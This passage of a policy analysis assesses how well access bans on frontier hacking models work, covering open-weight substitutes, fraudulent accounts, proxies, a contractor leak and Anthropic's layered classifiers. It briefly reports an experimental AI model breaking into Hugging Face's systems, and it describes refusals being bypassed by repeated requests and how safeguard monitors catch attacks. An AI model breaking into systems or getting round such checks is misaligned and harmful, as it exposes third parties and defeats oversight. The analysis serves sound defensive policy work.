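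The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops nearly all uses of that technique, but admits that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right that doing so would make the model less useful for ordinary repair work.

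Anthropic also published commitments that went into more detail than Lutnick's three:

- It will give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them before release.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently.
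- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It will help develop a voluntary industry standard, alongside a proposed common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### What the ban achieved

The order almost certainly sped up the fix. On June 12 Anthropic was publicly defending its safeguards, and by the end of the month it had built a classifier for a technique it still described as harmless. Amazon had reported the problem to Anthropic before the government got involved, so the company might have made some change anyway, but it would have had little reason to accept so many false positives for a finding it considered minor.

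Anthropic had reason to fix even a trivial fault, so the fact that it gave way is weak evidence that the government was right about the danger. The order had taken Anthropic's best models off the market while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed those plans.

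The order's effect on the commitments is harder to isolate. Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and had spent ten weeks discussing the approach behind the June 2 executive order. The dedicated teams and the wider access to safeguards appear to be new. Lutnick's threat to restore the controls also gives the government a way to enforce promises that would otherwise depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

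Nobody has shown that the shutdown prevented an attack. Anthropic said on June 12 that no one had told it of a Fable 5 jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and the government has not published an example. The government may have classified evidence, and a prevented attack would leave little trace. But even if the bypass was dangerous, Anthropic could have trained the new classifier while Fable 5 stayed online. The shutdown's direct benefit was therefore limited to preventing harm that attackers would have done with Fable 5 during the roughly 18 days it was offline and could not have done with another tool.

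It is also unclear whether the government used those days to harden its systems, as its official had said it needed to. Lutnick, in his public explanation on June 30, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" and two weeks of work with Anthropic, but did not mention better government defences. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the shutdown.

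## Can excluded users get the same capability from another model?

In June 2026, people shut out of Fable 5 could get the help described in Amazon's report from many other models. Anthropic said that no other model at the time matched Mythos 5's full hacking ability. Five months later, anyone could download a model that roughly equalled Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks.

### Anthropic's replication test

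After the order, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also named eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, that reproduced the single exploit demonstration in the report.

The behaviour was therefore not unique to Fable 5, and s in the formula was close to 1 for this one behaviour. Because one of the models is Chinese, foreigners whom the order excluded could get the same help without dealing with a US company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed, which matters because a model that rarely succeeds is a poorer substitute. But the result fits Moussouris's account, in which every flaw was already known or planted.

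Because the task was so easy, the test proves little about harder ones. Anthropic wrote that the bypass exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", and that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. The test is therefore good evidence against the fear that Amazon's bypass had given attackers something new, but it doesn't address the officials' fear that foreign intelligence services would get Mythos 5 itself.

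### Rival hosted models

Other hosted models quickly came close to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

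By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the task, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, according to a joint evaluation by AISI and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). But the testers switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on for the public. An attacker who loses access to one hosted model can fully replace it with another only by getting past the second provider's filters and monitoring.

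### How far open-weight models trail

No provider controls an open-weight model once it has been downloaded. Restricting a closed model can therefore keep a capability scarce for at most roughly the time between that model's release and the release of the first equally capable open-weight model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index of general ability. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The lag was 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The lag then grows daily until a better open model appears, so by December 3 the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind. Raschka adds that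 companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably closer to what a user would notice.

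General ability is also the wrong measure when the worry is hacking. Most estimates of the hacking lag are longer than Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding or exploiting a particular flaw. On these, GLM-5.2, a June release from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a test in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November.

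Epoch AI's index of hacking tests gave a similar result in October. Barry ranked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

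### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open model's average lag can hide a skill that it lacks completely. In July, CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack, moving through milestones from crashing the engine to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, which gives an attacker control, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

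Kimi K3 did better at complete attacks but still trailed the strongest US models. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for those models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

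Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's older ones. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (Data Governance Signal, *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*). Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled but Kimi as Moonshot released it (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

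With ten attempts each, three successes against two shows only that the models are similarly capable. These networks also test a different skill from ExploitBench. A model can be good at moving through a company's machines and still be poor at writing a new attack on a well-maintained browser, which was Kimi K3's weakness in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a close substitute for Mythos 5 in network attacks, but AISI's result doesn't show that it can replace Mythos 5 for every task.

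### How many months a ban can buy

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 148 days later. A perfectly enforced ban on Mythos 5 could therefore have kept people with no other access from having this level of ability to attack company networks for just under five months. The actual shutdown covered 18 days of that period. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months in hacking, a model released in December 2026 would lose its lead between April and July 2027.

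Those dates assume the best case for a ban, because some attackers will get past a hosted rival's safeguards before any open-weight model catches up, and others will evade the ban itself. However, a ban on one skill may stay effective for longer than the average lag if open models remain weak at that skill, as Kimi K3 was at taking control of a browser.

Open-weight releases make the share of attackers with a substitute, s, jump rather than rise by 0.1 a month, as it did in the invented example in the discussion of the formula. On November 3, a would-be attacker who wanted Mythos 5's skill at network attacks and could not get past a hosted model's safeguards had few alternatives. A day later, the weights of a model with about three trillion parameters were free. Running it takes far more than a home computer, but people can rent the machines, and at $42 for a successful attack the price will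 deter few criminals. A government using a restriction to gain time should therefore review it whenever a strong open-weight model appears, not only on a fixed date.

### Removing the skill before publishing the weights

Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag themselves. In August, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the delay to test the model's safeguards and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Two weeks is enough time for a partner to scan its most important code, but hardly enough to fix every flaw it finds and distribute the fixes.

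*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version trained with that material included.

| Model | Tasks solved |
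|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but preserved more than four fifths of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of what makes a model good at exploits is probably general skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

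Moonshot met its own aim on this test, because DeepSeek's model already did better than the released Kimi. But that also means the cuts protected few people, since an attacker who needs the lost performance can use DeepSeek's model. The cuts would have mattered more if DeepSeek had made them too. Even with them, Kimi K3.1 Pro became what AISI calls the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks.

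Whether a removal lasts depends on what the developer removed. Refusal training leaves the skill intact, and people who hold the weights can undo the training cheaply, as they can with Llama 2-Chat. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without undoing this training, by repeating a refused request a few times.

A missing skill is harder to restore because someone has to teach it to the model, but the method is known. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 at finding flaws by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and anyone with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro could try the same. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the cuts probably did not affect what the base had already learned. That would make retraining easier. Most criminals lack the money and expertise to retrain a model of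 this size, but a state's hackers may well have both. Moonshot's removal of the skill is therefore best seen as a small obstacle for less capable attackers.

### The US debate on banning Chinese models

Kimi K3 also started an argument in Washington about whether to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the measures that officials floated, including a declaration of national emergency to restrict dealings in Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, and export controls that would in some way apply to imports.

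The case for a ban is partly commercial and partly about safety. Officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation from Fable 5, which Moonshot denies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP." Tests partly support the safety argument. Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to develop exploits, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than US models did. Nobody can withdraw either model now that it has been released. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety group SaferAI argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" at all. His argument applies equally to American open-weight models, which the administration favours.

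US companies mostly opposed a ban. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against one, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling US models. It also supports safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

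Just Security's article proposes making such tests a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, wherever it comes from. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biological weapons, and for signs that a model could escape human control. Officials could withdraw a model from the market if later tests revealed a flaw. China already requires developers to submit models for approval before offering them to the public, although it checks them for political content. CAISI's work on Kimi K3 shows that a US agency can test a Chinese model without much help from its developer.

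JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, would regulate what people do rather than the code. The government could prosecute people who use fake accounts to copy a model or who steal trade secrets, and it could refuse to buy Chinese models for its own use. He also asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a US start-up that had improved one. A ban would have to define which models it covers, and it could easily misclassify a derivative hosted in Europe.

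A US ban looks close to useless as a defence against hacking once a model's weights are public. It would bind law-abiding American companies, but a ransomware gang abroad could still download the model. American defenders would lose a tool that some have needed. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the guardrails of a closed US model blocked the company's request for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

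Neither alternative removes this weakness. A test that controls access to the American market doesn't stop copies from circulating elsewhere, and prosecutors can rarely reach attackers in countries that protect them. Tests help most before the developer releases the weights, when a bad result can still change its decision. Testing a Chinese model that early requires the cooperation of its developer or of Beijing, so Just Security's proposal for a neutral international testing body is more relevant to hacking than its plan for the US market.

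According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had debated a ban by September and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly did not cover open models either.

### Are dangerous models coming anyway?

*'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reported in June that security experts thought the fight over Fable 5 was only delaying or masking the spread of such capabilities. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard, expected other companies to match Mythos and Fable within months and open-source models to take slightly longer. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, had already said in April that the world should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". They were right about the timing, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about seven months after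 Graham spoke.

Delay is worthwhile if defenders can finish something useful before the capability spreads. Browser makers, for example, can fix flaws so that later open-weight models cannot exploit them in updated browsers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

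A fix protects users only once they install it, though. Mozilla publishes its fixes in the browser's source code before the update goes out, and anyone can study a fix to work out the flaw behind it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the browser's users at more than 200 million. When models can do this, the days between a fix's publication and its installation become the most dangerous, and a head start of several months doesn't help an organisation that doesn't install updates. Papadatos similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

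Most defences against a pathogen take longer than seven months to put in place, so a delay of that length would mainly postpone the danger. The hacking figures also don't show how long the delay would last in biology, because AISI tested only hacking and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A government considering a restriction because of biological risks would need a separate measurement of how far open-weight models trail in that field.

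## Can an access ban keep determined users out?

The estimate that a ban on Mythos 5 could have gained just under five months assumed that nobody would evade it. In the formula, e is the share of people who evade a ban, and evidence from 2023 to 2026 suggests that e can be large. Scientists in countries without ChatGPT used it anyway, companies used thousands of false accounts to copy Claude, and the invitation-only release of Claude Mythos Preview leaked on its first day.

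### Checking who a user is

A provider that wants to exclude a group has to recognise its members. In June Anthropic had no reliable way to recognise foreign nationals, so it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A complete shutdown is hard to evade because the models are offline. It brings e close to zero, but it also raises L, the share of defensive use blocked, to 1.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that from July 8 it could ask users for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A spokesperson said that this applied only to a small subset of accounts, which Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave those users a way to appeal. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from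 flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the change raised privacy concerns.

Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes a somewhat wider use. Users may have to verify their identity to reach certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. Persona, an outside company, handles the process. It requires an original government photo ID, may also ask for a live selfie, and rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs.

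According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, a newer policy, in force since November 12, bars people and businesses in unsupported regions, including China, from using Claude. It also bars companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those regions.

An identity document is poor evidence for either test. A passport shows nationality, but not where its owner lives or who controls the owner's employer. A US driving licence doesn't show nationality, because foreign residents can hold one. No document shows what a person intends to do with a model. Someone who passes the check can also let another person use the account.

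Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes people who lost their accounts in October immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Some people with Chinese passports also lost their accounts, while others passed verification.

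Anthropic had not commented on these complaints, and its rules do not mention nationality. Its security team told the user in Georgia only that automated systems had found many signs of violations and that staff had confirmed them. The complaints come from the users themselves, and Anthropic may have had other grounds, such as an account opened in an unsupported country. But if the passports were the reason, Anthropic was treating nationality as a sign of location, and it excluded emigrants living where its rules allowed them to use Claude.

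These checks would only partly help if the government repeated the June order. Anthropic says verification typically takes under five minutes, so the company could take the model offline and then readmit people as they proved their US citizenship. It would have to stop accepting driving licences for this purpose, and Americans without a passport or similar document would have to wait.

### Insiders and suppliers

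A provider also has to trust the people it lets in. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the breach partly to a group member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also worked out where Anthropic hosted the model, helped by information from an earlier leak at another company. Members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

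The group had access for at least 14 days and still had it when Bloomberg published its article. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how long the access lasted or how far it extended. The group was "building simple websites" with the model, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, and there were no reports that the group had carried out cyberattacks. One member claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

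Anthropic said it was investigating. In The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company said it had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond the contractor's environment. That is reassuring about Anthropic's systems, but it doesn't establish what the group did with the model, and the evidence for harmless use is mostly the group's own account.

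The restriction also kept out the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job is to help protect critical systems, according to an Axios report cited by Tech Brew. The agency had no access to Mythos Preview during those two weeks, when a few hobbyists could use it.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. For example, if 3,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 100 people, it is just under 10%. A shorter access list is therefore much safer, but it reaches fewer defenders.

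Lindner also inferred, without offering evidence, that China must already have obtained the model if a random online group could. The breach makes the White House suspicion of Chinese access, which Albergotti reported in June, somewhat more plausible but does not confirm it. The breach also shows why checking customers isn't enough, since the weak point was a supplier. A nationality rule would not have excluded an American contractor.

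### False accounts and proxies

Most people who evade a ban on a commercial model don't need an insider, because they can pay someone else for access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba's Qwen laboratory in a letter to US senators. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Alibaba campaign ran between April and June through nearly 25,000 accounts.

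| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | When Anthropic made the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

According to Anthropic, the three companies it named in February got access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other leading models through large pools of false accounts. When a provider closes one account, the service replaces it. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, which made it harder to spot.

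Capping each account's usage would not have prevented this. The Alibaba figures come to about 1,150 exchanges per account. If each account was active for twelve weeks, that is about 14 exchanges a day, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. The February figures average only about 670 exchanges per account over the full campaigns.

In February Anthropic announced new systems for detecting coordinated use and stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had used most often to set up fraudulent accounts. The campaign it blames on Alibaba came afterwards and was larger than the previous three combined. The new measures therefore did not prevent large-scale evasion, although they may have helped Anthropic find the campaign within about three months.

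All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter controls on selling chips to China. Moonshot has denied the separate accusation about Kimi K3. The counts also cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, so they set a minimum on evasion. They can't be used to calculate e, because nobody knows how many people tried to get in and failed.

Individual users also evade the rules. Meduza mentions reports from early October that users in Russia and other unsupported regions who had been hiding their location were being blocked. Anthropic can evidently catch some of them, but they had been using Claude until then.

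### Chips in other countries

A company that cannot reach a restricted model may still be able to build an equal one if it has enough computing power. The United States limits sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese laboratories have rented time on such chips in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

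Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That is the worst case, since officials may grant some licences and data centres may find ways around the rule.

Bans on US models would stay effective for longer if Moonshot released its models more slowly. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the model that matched Mythos 5 in network attacks after 148 days, and a closed model would keep its lead for longer if the next such release came a year later. But the delay would matter little if Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba found the computing power to release an equally capable open-weight model first. The rule also has no effect on weights that are already public.

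Limits on chips may be harder to evade than limits on accounts. A data centre is expensive and stays in one place, and its owner has a business to lose, whereas a proxy service can replace a closed account the same day. Anthropic argues that chip limits would also restrict distillation, because copying a model on a large scale requires advanced chips as well as access to its answers. The rule is weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

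### National blocks

The best evidence on how people respond when a whole country loses access covers events in 2023, when models were much weaker. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March and lifted the block about four weeks later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used data from other EU countries to estimate how Italians would have behaved without the block, and compared the estimate with their actual behavior.

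Virtual private networks (VPNs) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the block, Google's measure of Italian searches about VPNs was 52.2 percentage points above the estimate, and over the week it averaged 20.6 points above. Google standardises this measure for each country, so these figures aren't shares of all searches. Use of Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, barely changed through its ordinary entry points but rose by about 9.4% through unlisted ones, which are harder to block.

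Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that Italians looked for ways around the block and found them. The searches fell back over the next three days, as they would have whether people had succeeded or given up. The study had no daily figures for actual VPN use. It also notes that many employers forbid these tools on their networks, so people may have evaded the block at home but not at work.

Other results from the same study suggest that the block did keep some people out. The study tracked more than 36,000 software developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for four working days before the block and four after. Overall output in Italy did not change significantly, but the share of Italian developers who closed an issue (a recorded bug or task) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.42%. This result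 weakens after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

Less experienced developers unexpectedly did more work, and project owners accepted a larger share of their code. The block could have changed their work, for better or worse, only if it reduced at least some developers' access to ChatGPT. They still had other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, so the study measures the effect of losing one product, not AI in general.

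A longer-lasting restriction seems to have been less effective. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), from the University of Chicago, tested whether scientists in those countries used it anyway. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve", and applied it to preprints, papers scientists post online before formal publication. By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere.

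Higher demand could explain part of this, because scientists who write in a second language have more use for a program that polishes their English. Use in those countries might have been even higher without the restriction. To test the demand explanation, the researchers compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, since demand should be high in all of them. Use was again higher in the countries with restrictions.

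The comparison doesn't show that restricting ChatGPT makes people use it more, because countries differ in many other ways. The classifier also detects the style of a text, not who had the account, so a co-author abroad may have done some of the polishing. Still, an effective restriction should have led to visibly lower use in the restricted countries, and the study didn't find that. The scientists only wanted better abstracts and were not determined attackers, yet the obstacles were too small to stop many of them.

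It is easy to evade a ban to polish an abstract, though, because the task takes a few minutes and any working account will do. Someone who wants help with a long cyberattack needs lasting access and may lose it partway through. Both studies are therefore better evidence about blocks on widely available chatbots than about restrictions on a tightly held model such as Mythos 5.

### Which attackers friction stops

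A ban can reduce harm even if some people evade it. It deters people who won't make the effort to get around it and makes access harder for the rest, whose evasion leaves traces that investigators can follow.

How many people a ban deters depends on how the provider distributes the model. People used tens of thousands of false accounts to access the publicly sold versions of Claude, whereas the known breach of Mythos Preview involved a handful of people. Some of that difference must come from demand and undiscovered leaks, but a model that only invited organisations can use is harder to resell than one that anyone with a payment card can buy. Blocking sign-ups from certain countries is a much weaker obstacle.

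Evasion also costs money. Someone has to create thousands of accounts, pay for their use and replace the ones that get closed. But proxy services spread these costs over all their customers, so a buyer doesn't need the skill or budget to run a network of accounts. A ban may therefore deter far fewer amateurs than it would if each had to do this work alone.

There is better evidence that evasion leaves traces. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

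Such traces are most useful against people who use a model heavily. Anthropic points out that a single distillation prompt may look harmless, and that the pattern appears only when similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times through coordinated accounts. An attacker looking for one flaw in one program needs far fewer exchanges and may never stand out, so friction is a better defence against distillation than against a single break-in.

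Traces also have to lead to some consequence. Writing for the Atlantic Council, Schnapper-Casteras recommends limiting offending companies' access to advanced chips and large-scale computing. That penalty threatens a laboratory that plans to train more models, but not a criminal gang that needs only a few weeks of access to somebody else's model.

Friction therefore mainly stops curious amateurs and opportunistic criminals who don't know where to buy access or don't think it worth the price. Organised criminals can pay a proxy, and states can do that or recruit an insider. Lutnick's letter reportedly named foreign military intelligence users as a risk, but they are among the people best able to evade a rule based on nationality. The June order kept them out mainly because Anthropic responded by switching the models off.

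The skill of the users who evade a ban matters more than their number. The 100 attackers in the invented example could fall into two groups. Ninety are casual, would each do 0.5 units of harm per month, and have a 5% chance of evading the ban. Ten are determined, would each do 5.5 units, and have a 90% chance of evading it. Without the ban, total harm is still 100 units per month, an average of 1 per attacker.

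The ban now keeps out 86.5 of the 100 people on average, so e is 0.135 when calculated from the number of people. But the ban prevents only 48.25 of the 100 units of harm, because most of the people who get through are the dangerous ones. If a fifth of each group has a substitute and defenders again lose 30 units, the ban yields 0.8 × 48.25 − 30, or +8.6. Using the number of people instead would give +39.2. The formula should therefore use the share of potential harm that gets past the ban as e, which a count of closed accounts doesn't measure.

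## How well do layered safeguards hold under attack?

For safeguards, e is the share of potential harm that gets past every layer of filtering and monitoring. The most detailed public evidence on e comes from Fable 5. When Anthropic restored the model in July 2026, the company knew of no jailbreak that unlocked the model's full hacking ability, although UK government testers had made partial progress toward one within days.

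### One request through Fable 5's defences

If someone asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a company's web server, the model may refuse because Anthropic trained it to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rough idea of how well this training works. Testers sent Mythos 5 single harmful requests in 16 areas and seven languages, with no outside filters, and it avoided helping in about 97% of cases. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a fake-account influence campaign one at a time, the model refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones added up to. Refusal training is probably less dependable for an exploit, since a penetration tester may have good reason to ask for one.

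A classifier therefore checks the conversation separately, in two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The check covers answers as well as requests, so it can still catch an exploit that began with an innocent-looking question.

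Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, disguised versions of them, and attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, distillation, and work on building frontier AI models.

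In a test where no one tried to evade them, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write exploits for flaws in Chrome's engine. They took 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300, so an attacker may get some work out of Fable 5 before the block. That work seems to be worth little, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests when blocked requests got no answer.

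Normally, though, Opus 4.8 answers a blocked request instead, and the user sees a notice. Software that calls the model through Anthropic's API gets a refusal with a reason unless the developer has turned on this fallback. Fallback reduces what an attacker can get but doesn't eliminate it. On flaws in an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was smaller on the Chrome test, where Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%.

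A rule Anthropic introduced in June also requires requests to be kept for 30 days, both on its own platform and on other companies' services that offer the model. Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Staff can search these records for attacks spread over many requests and for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. For earlier models, Anthropic already ran more powerful classifiers after the fact to find attempted jailbreaks.

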